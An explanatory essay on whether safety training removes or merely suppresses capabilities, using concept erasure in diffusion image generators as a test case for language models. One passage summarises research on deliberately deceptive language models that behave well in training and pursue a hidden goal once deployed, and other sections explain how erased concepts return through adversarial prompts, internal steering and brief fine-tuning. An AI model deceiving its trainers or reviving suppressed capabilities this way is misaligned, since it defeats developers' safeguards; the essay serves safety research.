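# Image Generators as Test Cases for Whether Safety Training Removes Capabilities or Suppresses Them

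## Background: how image generators and language models work, and why they are compared

After an AI model has learned most of what it can do, developers give it safety training to stop it from producing unwanted outputs. A chatbot trained this way declines requests for dangerous instructions, and an image generator no longer imitates a living artist's style. The unwanted outputs become rare in ordinary use, but this doesn't show what happened inside the model. The training may have removed the capability, leaving the model no closer to producing the output than a comparable model that never learned it, or suppressed the capability, leaving most of what produces the output in place.

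Whether safety training removes a capability or only suppresses it matters because a suppressed capability can come back through an unusual prompt or a little further training. Most of the worry is about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. But it may be useful to study the question first in image generators, because anyone can look at their outputs.

### From noise to picture

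A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Research on removing concepts from these generators deals mostly with diffusion models, which the textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes as the technology behind the leading systems.

Diffusion is easiest to follow from the training side. In the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a training program takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε, drawn afresh for every pixel:

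xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the step number t grows. At small t the mixture xₜ looks like the photograph with faint grain, and by the last of 1,000 steps almost nothing of the photograph remains. A neural network receives the mixture and the step number and guesses the noise. The network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the guess and the true noise, over many photographs and noise levels. Good guesses require information about what pictures look like. For example, to separate a steeple from the noise in a very noisy photograph, the weights have to hold some information about steeples.

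A network that predicts noise can also make pictures. Generation starts from pure noise, and different starting noise produces a different picture. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts a scaled part of that prediction and adds a little fresh randomness, and the cycle repeats at the next lower step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, while many later systems need 50 or fewer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail. For example, a church might begin as a pale block against a darker band and acquire its tower and windows later.

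Running the diffusion process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran it on compressed versions instead. An encoder network shrinks each training image to a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on these grids, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in much of the research on concept erasure, has this design. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide it into an image autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together), a denoising network and a text encoder. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the denoising network is a U-Net, which narrows the image representation layer by layer and then widens it again. Newer generators often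 replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture of most language models.

### How the prompt steers the picture

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion typically borrows this part from CLIP, a model that its developers trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors then enter the denoising network through layers called cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

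Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the half-formed image supplies a query, a row of the matrix Q. Each piece of the prompt supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a church on a hill", positions in the lower half of the picture may draw mostly on "hill" and those above mostly on "church". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the weights as a "soft alignment" between text and image.

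Cross-attention is only one part of the network, and other parts can contribute to an object that the prompt never names. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, made from different prompts, only one of which contained the word "car". How cross-attention contributed to the car depended on whether the prompt contained the word. Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention weights a "gateway to the prompt". Self-attention layers, which relate positions in the image to one another, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. The evidence is one pair of pictures with heat maps, which is more an illustration than a measurement.

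Most generators also amplify the prompt's influence, by a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program drops the caption at random in some fraction of cases, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

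Here z is the current noisy image, c the encoded prompt and ∅ an empty prompt. The first term is the unconditional prediction, the bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the weight w sets how much of that difference to apply. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the prompt has no effect at w = 0, the result is the plain conditional prediction at w = 1, and the process overshoots in the prompt's direction above 1. For example, if the unconditional prediction at one point in the grid is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.3, a weight of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. Ho and Salimans use a weight that is one lower, so their 4 is equivalent to 5 here. Higher weights produce images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

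If an erasure edit makes the prediction for "church" equal to the prediction for an empty prompt, the bracket in the formula is zero, and no value of w will make that word steer the image toward a church. The edit can still leave the unconditional prediction unchanged, and the network learned that prediction from the same photographs, including those of churches.

### Language models and the stages of training

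A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Ho and colleagues liken diffusion sampling to this step-by-step generation, but a diffusion model revises the whole picture at each step, while a language model normally doesn't change tokens it has already produced.

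Both kinds of model acquire most of their capabilities in pretraining, a long first phase of training on very large datasets. Language models learn to predict the next token in text, while image generators learn to predict noise in captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further, on fewer examples or towards a narrower goal, and can be far smaller than pretraining. According to Gandikota and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on images filtered from a collection of five billion took 150,000 GPU-hours. Their own fine-tuning method for erasing a concept takes 1,000 updates, each on a single example. Such a small change may leave most of what the model learned in pretraining untouched, although a small change in the right place could also do a great deal of damage.

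Forms of safety training differ in what they try to achieve. Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of refusals, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's judgements of its answers. Refusal training aims to change how the model behaves, and does not require the model to lack the relevant knowledge. To decline requests for a dangerous recipe and still answer harmless chemistry questions, a model has to be able to tell them apart.

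Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has learned. In the classic version, as Gandikota and colleagues describe it, the edited model should behave as if it had never been trained on particular data. Work on language models often extends this aim to a whole topic, without an exact list of the documents the model learned it from.

Concept erasure, the counterpart for image generators, edits a model so that it no longer depicts a chosen object, style, person or type of content. A model learns what a church looks like from a large and unknown part of its training set, so there is no short list of pictures to remove. Kim and Qi state the goal as ensuring that a prompt containing the concept never yields an image typical of it. Taken literally, this is a condition on the model's outputs, not its weights. Some developers of erasure methods have claimed more. Gandikota and colleagues wrote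 that their approach "directly removes the concept from the model's parameters", and gave this as a reason the edited weights would be safe to distribute.

### The missing church

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) tests concept erasure on ten everyday object classes, including "church". An image classifier, a network that labels the contents of pictures, recognised a church in 73.8 percent of the pictures that the original Stable Diffusion generated for that class, and in 8.4 percent after the erasure edit. With an earlier erasure method, tested for comparison, the figure was 54.2 percent.

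When a model that has had the concept of a church erased is asked for one, it usually produces an ordinary picture of something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that researchers often count a coherent picture without the concept as a successful erasure. They compare this to how an unedited model also produces a coherent picture when given a random string of letters, so the erased model seems to treat "church" as a word it never learned. But this comparison concerns only the word, and a model could fail to connect "church" with anything while its weights still hold everything needed to draw one.

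Breaking the link between a prompt and the part of a generator that makes images can be enough to remove an object from its pictures. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) does this by changing only the text encoder. The researchers erased the Eiffel Tower from an encoder and then plugged that encoder into DreamShaper, a generator from the Stable Diffusion community. The tower disappeared from DreamShaper's pictures too, even though the part that turns noise into images was unaltered and still contained whatever had produced Eiffel Towers before.

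At the other extreme, an edit could leave the route intact but destroy the knowledge it leads to. The word "church" would still steer the denoising network in the same direction as before, but the network could no longer render naves and steeples and might produce a similar kind of building instead. Someone who only types the prompt and looks at the image may be unable to tell this case from the Eiffel Tower case. Distinguishing them requires a test that avoids the usual route, such as having the model fill a hole in a photograph of a church or finish an image of a church that the unedited model has half completed. Lu and colleagues used both of these tests and several others.

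The same ambiguity arises when a language model declines to answer or replies as if it had no information about the topic. The reply alone is not enough to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but no longer produces it in response to an ordinary question.

### Model organisms

Using one system to learn about another has a long history in biology. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) defines model organisms as non-human species that scientists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, particularly more complex ones. In *Life in the lab*, an episode of the Big Biology podcast with the two philosophers, the hosts say that biologists broadly accept this definition. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of model organisms that included the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish,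 a roundworm and budding yeast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026).

In their later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish a model organism's scope (how many other species the results extend to) from its target (which phenomena it models). A fly, for example, can be a good model for heredity but a poor one for lungs. Philosophers disagree about what justifies extending results from one species to another. Some appeal to common descent and to mechanisms that evolution has conserved, others to the techniques and shared resources that a research community builds up around the organism. Bolker, in *Model Organisms*, a review of Ankeny and Leonelli's 2020 book, adds that a species becomes a model only once scientists have decided that it is a reliable tool.

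AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" for a related purpose. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023) proposed deliberately building language models with a dangerous failure so that researchers could study it under controlled conditions. The main concern was deception, such as a model behaving well during training and then pursuing a different goal once in use. Natural cases are hard to study because a model that deceives well will also escape detection. The paper therefore proposed starting with models that researchers know are deceptive because they made them so.

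In one experiment from the proposal, researchers prompt a language model to pursue an odd goal and label every input as either training or deployment. The model writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad that does not affect its score. The researchers then train it to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, switch the label from training to deployment, and check whether the odd goal resurfaces. Such demonstrations vary in realism. In the weakest, the model shows the failure because researchers trained or prompted it to, which proves only that the failure is possible. In the strongest, the failure appears even though the training was meant to discourage it.

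Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism that produces a failure in the laboratory may differ from the one that would produce it in practice, so a remedy for the first may not work on the second. They call this "a real risk" and propose building many different model organisms and looking for explanations that hold across all of them. One Alignment Forum commenter on the proposal doubted that early model organisms would be strong evidence about what happens outside the laboratory, but still thought the approach promising. A later reviewer on the forum judged that this class of experiment had proved very fruitful.

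An image generator with a concept erased would be a model organism in a looser sense. Hubinger and colleagues wanted language models to stand in for other language models, whereas here an image generator would stand in for a language model. The experimenter also knows less at the outset. Someone who plants a deceptive goal knows it is there, but someone who erases churches knows only that the model could produce them before the edit, and has to find out whether it still can by some other means.

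### The case for image generators

The argument for giving image generators this role needs four premises:

1. The outputs of image generators are easier to judge than those of language models. A person can see at a glance whether a picture contains a church, and a detector can check thousands of pictures automatically. Deciding whether a paragraph displays real knowledge of a subject may take an expert, and the paragraph may be partly right.
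2. There is a usable standard of removal. To say that a capability has gone, one needs to know what its absence looks like, and the natural comparison is a similar model that never learned the concept. For the church, that means a generator whose training pictures included no churches.
3. The available tests can tell suppression from removal. Some look for a hidden capability without changing the weights, by means of unusual prompts or partial pictures. Others train the edited model further and measure how quickly the concept returns. The premise is that results on these tests differ between a model that has lost churches and one that has only stopped showing them.
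4. Findings about image generators carry over to language models. Both are neural networks, both go through pretraining and then fine-tuning, and many newer generators share the transformer architecture. Research has moved in this direction before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how work on the features and circuits inside neural networks, much of it on vision models at first, later expanded to language models.

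The argument fails in a different way depending on which premise is false. If pictures are no easier to judge than text, image generators lose their main attraction, although experiments on them could still be sound. Without a standard of removal, there is nothing to compare a test result against. If a model generates churches again after fifty steps of retraining, for example, nobody can say whether fifty is few. If the tests cannot distinguish removal from suppression, the results are ambiguous even when the outputs are clear. And if the findings do not carry over to language models, the experiments may explain a good deal about churches in Stable Diffusion but not what a chatbot can still do after it has learned to refuse.

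## What suppression and removal mean

If a generator with churches erased draws a barn for the prompt "a church on a hill", another prompt or a little further training might still produce a church. The claim that the model cannot draw churches is therefore incomplete without specifying what the tester had access to and how much effort the tester spent.

### Access and effort

A tester with access to prompts chooses the text and sometimes supplies part of a picture. A tester with access to internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network runs, can read and change those numbers. A tester with access to the weights can also train the network further. Effort can mean the number of prompts tried, training steps run or example pictures used.

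Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes limits of this kind part of the definition. A system's capability is the set of targets it can reach within a given budget of work and a given allowance of input. For a single target the condition is

w(λ) ≤ b

where b is the budget, λ limits the length of the input, and w(λ) is the least work that reaches the target with an input no longer than that. Suppose the cheapest way to get a church out of the edited generator is a search through 3,000 prompts, and the search counts as work. The generator then has the capability on a budget of 10,000 prompts and lacks it on a budget of 100. The limit on input matters because an input can do part of the job. A half-finished picture of a church may already contain the steeple, in which case the network has contributed less than the finished picture suggests.

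Further training changes the system under test. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. They still accept fine-tuning as indirect evidence, because a model that needs very little of it, compared with its original training, probably had the ability already. They also suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the computing power required. A relearning test trains the edited model further and measures how fast the capability returns. On this view, the test shows how far the edited model is from one that draws churches, but doesn't directly show what the edited model can do as it stands.

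### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the distinction with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may fail to do so in a badly lit room. They argue that evaluations of AI models often confuse competence with performance.

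On their account, a model has a capability if, under at least some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model counts as trying as long as the task is the best explanation of its output. A tester can check this by altering the input. The output should change when the substance of the question changes and stay the same when only the wording does. This excludes accidental successes. For example, a language model told to answer every question with 57 will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition.

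Harding and Sharadin apply the account to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that, for most capabilities, the trained model would still succeed if it tried but tries less often, which counts as suppression. They also compare an external filter that catches every harmful output to bubble wrap around a vase. A person keeps the general ability to break the vase but can't break it while the wrapping is on. Similarly, the model keeps the harmful capability, although the model and the filter together lack it.

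*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to diffusion models. Its example of competence without performance is a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of the two languages. The formal definition describes pictures by concepts such as shape, colour and size. A class of pictures fixes the values of some of these concepts, as "blue circles" fixes colour and shape. A model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class it saw in training, it can produce pictures of a class that differs only in that concept. For example, a model trained on blue circles can alter colour if it can also produce red or green circles.

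The definition deliberately leaves open how the tester gets the model to produce the pictures, so a capability can exist even when ordinary prompts fail. It also sets no limit on effort, so no one can use it to say that a capability is absent without adding a budget like Sunehag's.

### Small blue circles

Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of circles. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. The prompts were short lists of numbers for colour and size instead of sentences. To judge the results, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures of all four kinds, and it made no errors on held-out examples.

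They saved copies of each model during training and tried to get small blue circles from each copy in three ways. The ordinary prompt gave colour and size in the same form as in training. An exaggerated prompt specified a stronger blue, for example (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) for red, green and blue instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The remaining method changed the internal conditioning, the vector h into which the network converts the prompt:

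h′ = h + α · h_blue − β · h_large

This adds some of the component for "blue" and subtracts some of the component for "large", with α and β setting the amounts.

In five training runs with different random starting points, changing the internal conditioning consistently produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. Exaggerated prompts began to work at about the same time. Ordinary prompts took about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in others. So for roughly 2,000 steps, and sometimes longer, the models could draw small blue circles but didn't when given ordinary prompts. Before step 6,000 or so, none of the methods worked. Given an ordinary prompt, a copy of the model from step 4,000 and a copy from step 7,000 could therefore draw the same wrong picture, the first because it lacked the capability and the second because the prompt didn't trigger it.

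The comparison isn't quite even, because Park and colleagues tried four values each of α and β and took the best result from five colour settings, while the ordinary prompt had only one form. The extra attempts may explain some of the head start. But they failed early in training, so something in the models must have changed by about step 6,000. The gap also appeared in a variant with circles and triangles, where the researchers hid the colour in half of the prompts for red triangles and then tested blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

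The researchers then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as gender and hats, and left women with hats out of the training pictures. The model did not learn to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts within 2 million training steps, and its attempts looked more like women without hats. But changing the internal conditioning did produce women with hats, and accuracy with this method rose at around 500,000 steps.

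Park and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Colour and size are simple concepts that combine freely, while many real concepts are hierarchical or consist of relations between things. The framework assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a vector space, and most of the evidence comes from synthetic pictures. The experiment shows that a capability can exist without appearing under ordinary prompts, but because nobody had suppressed anything in these models, it doesn't show that safety training leaves capabilities in that state.

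### Three criteria for removal

Prompts that fail to produce a concept are not enough to show that it has been removed, so researchers have proposed stricter criteria. Three of these roughly correspond to the levels of forgetting in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026): behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations and true forgetting.

**No output.** The simplest criterion is that no tested input produces the concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write the aim of current erasure methods as

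p(x ∈ X | c) = 0 for every c in C

where X is the set of pictures that show the concept and C is the set of prompts that the method targets. The criterion is easy to check, and it covers what matters to people who can only type prompts. But C is always a limited set that somebody chose, and Liu and Zhang point out that the concept may return after a slight change to the prompt or the weights. Sunehag sets out what a proof of inability would take. Every allowed input has to fail, and the detector has to recognise every output that meets the target, including odd-looking churches. An experiment with a few thousand prompts can't establish that.

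A rate of exactly zero is also too strict a standard. Harding and Sharadin imagine a language model that picks every token at random, which has almost no capabilities but still has a tiny chance of producing any given text. A tester therefore needs to know what rate is low enough. The church rate of 8.4 percent that remained after the edit in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* could come from a remnant of the concept or from the classifier mistaking other buildings for churches. A tester could find out by measuring the rate for a model that never learned churches.

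In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) count a class as deleted only if the representations specific to it are gone from every layer of the network. They call a class suppressed if these representations remain in the middle layers and are hidden only at the output.

In a test on image classifiers, researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled images, and fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. To find features specific to birds, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. They copied the values of these features from the original network into the unlearned one while it processed a picture, and checked whether it recognised birds again.

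After most of the methods, the intervention restored recognition of the birds. But it did the same in a network fine-tuned afresh from the pretrained base without any birds, which is supposed to be the clean case. That network recognised 0 percent of the birds before the intervention and between 96 and nearly 100 percent after it, depending on the layer. Only one method, which resets layers, kept recognition at 0 percent at every layer tested on both datasets.

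So a network can fail this criterion even though its fine-tuning included no birds. The result is weaker evidence against the criterion than it looks, because the retrained network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains birds. But even a network trained without any images of birds would have features for wings and sky, learned from aeroplanes, and it isn't clear which of these should count as traces of birds.

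The test also supplies some of the information it is meant to detect, because Jang and colleagues insert information from the original network and amplify the difference between the two networks tenfold. A recovery may therefore show only that the later layers can still use this information, even if the earlier layers no longer produce it. Jang and colleagues also caution that sparse autoencoders can extract features from networks with random weights.

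The remaining criterion is that the edited model has **no advantage** over one that never learned the concept. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts removal as complete if restoring the capability takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", similarly reserves the term for methods that approximate retraining without the data to be forgotten. A method that preserves a capability the model has only because of that data counts as suppression, editing or alignment.

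Choosing the model to compare with is difficult. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) consider what developers would have to leave out of the training data to get a model that never learned Spiderman. If they left out only the copyrighted images, the data would still include photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, but leaving out everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue would remove far too much.

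They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include personal photographs from places such as Disney World. For churches, someone would have to decide whether to leave out cathedrals, village skylines and wedding photographs, and each choice gives a different control and perhaps a different verdict. Two models trained on the same data can also differ, so one control may not be enough, and training even one is often too expensive for large models.

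Despite this, "no advantage" is the best definition of removal, because a model that never learned the concept will pass it, apart from chance differences between training runs. Such a model can fail "no output" if it produces the concept by generalising, and "no trace" if related concepts have left similar features.

### Hard cases

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the edit broke only the link between the tower's name and its appearance. The edited generator passes the outputs test if testers use only prompts that contain the name, but it might fail if they give it part of a photograph of the tower to complete. It fails the traces test and very probably the advantage test, since learning a new link between a word and a picture should take much less training than learning what the tower looks like.

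Whether a capability was removed or suppressed also depends on what counts as the system, because the text encoder may have lost something that the denoising network still has. Park and colleagues looked for a similar split in their small models. They took the module that converts prompts into internal conditioning, as it was at the end of training, and put it into copies of the same model saved earlier in training. In some of the five runs, these copies could draw small blue circles from about the point in training when the other interventions began to work. In other runs this failed, so the link to the prompt and the ability to draw are not always separable.

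Small blue circles are also a concept that a model can assemble from parts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes more generally that a model trained without certain examples may still get them right by generalising. Suppose someone erases unicorns from a generator that can still draw horses and horns. A description of a white horse with one horn might well produce a unicorn. The erasure would then have failed judged by the generator's outputs, but it may still be complete in the sense of "no advantage", if a generator that never saw a unicorn does equally well with the same description. A developer who wants no pictures of unicorns would need to suppress them even after removing the concept.

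Removal can also take away more than the developer wants. *Position* points out that if the data to be forgotten also contributed to another capability, a model equivalent to one retrained without that data must lose that contribution too. For example, if pictures of unicorns helped the generator learn to draw horses, removing their influence should make its horses slightly worse.

A generator whose weights have all been scrambled satisfies every criterion, because it draws no churches, has no trace of them and has no advantage over one that never learned them. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning can be effective by removing so much that the model can't produce anything useful, but that this arguably isn't a success because it isn't targeted. Each criterion therefore needs a companion test of the model's other capabilities. For example, the method that resets layers needs one because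 a network that can't classify anything would also score 0 percent on birds.

Milder damage is harder to notice. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), suppression methods made models forget too much and left them further from a model retrained without the data than methods designed to restore the earlier distribution did. A damaged model may also relearn everything slowly, including churches, and someone running a relearning test could mistake this for removal.

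The last hard case is a concept that a generator can learn from five pictures. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method for personalising generators, uses a few photographs to tie a made-up word to a new subject, such as somebody's cat. Liu and Zhang used it to bring back erased concepts, and they describe a possible paradox in developing erasure and personalisation side by side. They hold that a concept was not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights brings it back. But a small change can also add the cat, which was never in the model. If five pictures can teach churches both to the edited model and to one that never learned them, quick recovery is not evidence that anything survived the edit. Liu and Zhang did not test a model that had never learned the concept, so their recovery results alone can't rule this out. The pictures also give the model information about churches, so the budget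 has to count examples as well as training steps.

Even complete removal gives little protection when five pictures can teach a concept, because an attacker who has the weights could teach it just as easily to a model that had never learned it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* equates true forgetting with a defence that holds against every kind of attacker, including those who have the weights, which can't be right for such a concept.

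### Degrees of removal

The amount of retraining needed to recover a capability gives a scale between suppression and removal. Suppose the edited model needs e training steps to reach a given score on churches, and a never-trained control needs n. The ratio e/n is near 0 when the edit removed almost nothing and near 1 when it left the model with no advantage over the control. If n is 1,000, recovery after 50 steps gives a ratio of 0.05, and recovery after 900 steps gives 0.9.

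An edited model can also be harder to teach than the control, which puts the ratio above 1. In *DETER* (2026), suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made language models more resistant to relearning than filtering medical texts out of the data did. In *UNO* (2025), edited image generators recovered a handwritten digit less readily than a retrained control, but recovered a facial attribute more readily.

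The ratio could still change with different example pictures, a different learning rate or a different target score. It also doesn't measure how well the edit holds up against unusual prompts. An edit could make churches very hard to produce by prompting but very easy to restore by training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts making a capability even somewhat harder to restore as a reduction in risk, particularly for models that developers keep on their own servers. The same edit reduces risk much less if anyone can download the generator and train it further.

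## How concept erasure changes an image generator

The design of an erasure method gives some idea of whether it will remove a concept or only suppress it. Lu and colleagues call an edit guidance-based avoidance if it only changes where the prompt steers the picture, which is a kind of suppression. They call it destruction-based removal if it makes pictures of the concept themselves unlikely. This comes closer to removal, although an edit can also do a lot of damage without removing the concept.

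Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter only the generation process, for example by rewriting the prompt or by steering away from a concept during denoising. Kim and Qi call these inference-time interventions. They can only suppress a concept, because anyone who runs the model without them gets the original generator. It is less obvious whether methods that change the weights remove a concept or suppress it.

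### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues call their fine-tuning method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It aims for a new model that produces a picture x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(x) is the original model's probability of producing the image x, P_old(c | x) is that model's probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce a certain picture of a church and a certain picture of a barn, and it assigns "church" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With η = 1, the barn picture becomes 90 times as likely as the church picture. The church picture becomes rarer, but its probability doesn't reach zero. The research notes *Erasing Undesired Concepts from Diffusion Models* also point out this limitation.

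A diffusion model predicts noise, not the probabilities of whole pictures, so the goal needs translating. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with P_old(x | c) · P_old(c) / P_old(x). Taking the gradient with respect to the picture then eliminates P_old(c), which is the same for every picture:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η · [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

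Each gradient points towards more likely pictures. At a given noise level, a diffusion model's noise prediction is this gradient multiplied by a negative factor, and because the factor is the same in every term, it cancels. The result is ESD's training target:

ε_new(z, c) ← ε_old(z, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. With the earlier numbers, an unconditional prediction of 0.2 and a conditional one of 0.3, setting η = 1 gives a target of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. At a guidance weight of 5, the original model gave 0.7. If the edited model predicts 0.1 for "church" and its unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, the same weight gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.3, so the word now pushes the picture away from churches.

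The training requires no photographs. In each update, the edited model partly denoises an image for the prompt "church". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The training program combines these predictions into a target and adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues multiplied the difference between the frozen model's two predictions by ten and ran it through the decoder to show what it contains. For prompts such as "Van Gogh" and "church", patterns typical of the style or object became visible.

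ESD's training departs from its derivation. The formula gives a target for the unconditional prediction, the one the model makes without a prompt. But as *Erasing Undesired Concepts from Diffusion Models* notes, ESD applies that target to the prediction for the prompt that names the concept. A model could therefore meet the target perfectly without any change to its unconditional prediction or to the influence that pictures of churches have on it.

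Erasing one concept can also change others, and how much depends on which weights the training adjusts. The ESD-x variant adjusts only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and the ESD-u variant adjusts all the other layers of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, pictures in other artists' styles hardly changed, but ESD-u removed aspects of his style from many of them. They recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for objects and unsafe content, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

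In a user study of five modern styles, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was a real work by the artist. The average was 3.85 for real works, 3.21 for pictures from the original model and 1.12 for pictures made after ESD-x. The erasure worked very well for prompts that named the artist, the only case ESD-x trains on.

ESD-x should therefore suppress the concept rather than remove it. ESD-u is harder to classify because it alters layers that help draw the object, though it too trains only the response to the concept's name. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) examined the network's individual neurons and identified "concept neurons" as those that an erasure edit changes most. ESD had made them inactive for the ordinary prompt, but an adversarial prompt, which a search program constructs to bring the concept back, reactivated them. This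 fits suppression, although the neurons that an edit changes most aren't necessarily the ones that hold most of the concept.

### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* replaces the training with a single calculation. The method, UCE, changes only the matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. For each such matrix W_old, it looks for the new matrix W that minimises

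Σ_E ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

E is the set of concepts to erase and P is the set to preserve. The target vᵢ is the original matrix's output for a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for unsafe content. The first sum is small when the erased concepts produce their replacements' outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same outputs as before.

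The objective is an ordinary least-squares problem, so setting its derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old·cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed concepts together cover every dimension of the prompt vectors. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the objective, λ‖W − W_old‖², for any change to the matrix. The penalty guarantees that the inverse exists and keeps the new matrix close to the old one.

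The edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts at once. CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts. After UCE erased 100 artists, the score was 30.1, close to the original model's 31.3. After it erased 500, the score was 21.1, and image quality had also fallen sharply.

### A church, a barn and a chapel

A small example shows what such an edit does. Suppose prompt vectors have three numbers, with e₁ = (1, 0, 0) standing for "church", e₂ = (0, 1, 0) for "barn" and e₃ = (0, 0, 1) for "chapel". The old matrix has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by e₁ gives its first column, (1, 0), and multiplying it by e₃ gives the same output. Suppose later layers turn (1, 0) into a steeple and (0, 1) into a plain gable.

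The edit should redirect "church" to (0, 1) and preserve the other two words. With these vectors, the matrix to invert is the identity, so W is the left-hand bracket of the solution. Its columns are the three desired outputs, and its rows are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

| Prompt vector | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| e₁, "church" | (1, 0), steeple | (0, 1), gable |
| e₂, "barn" | (0, 1), gable | (0, 1), gable |
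| e₃, "chapel" | (1, 0), steeple | (1, 0), steeple |

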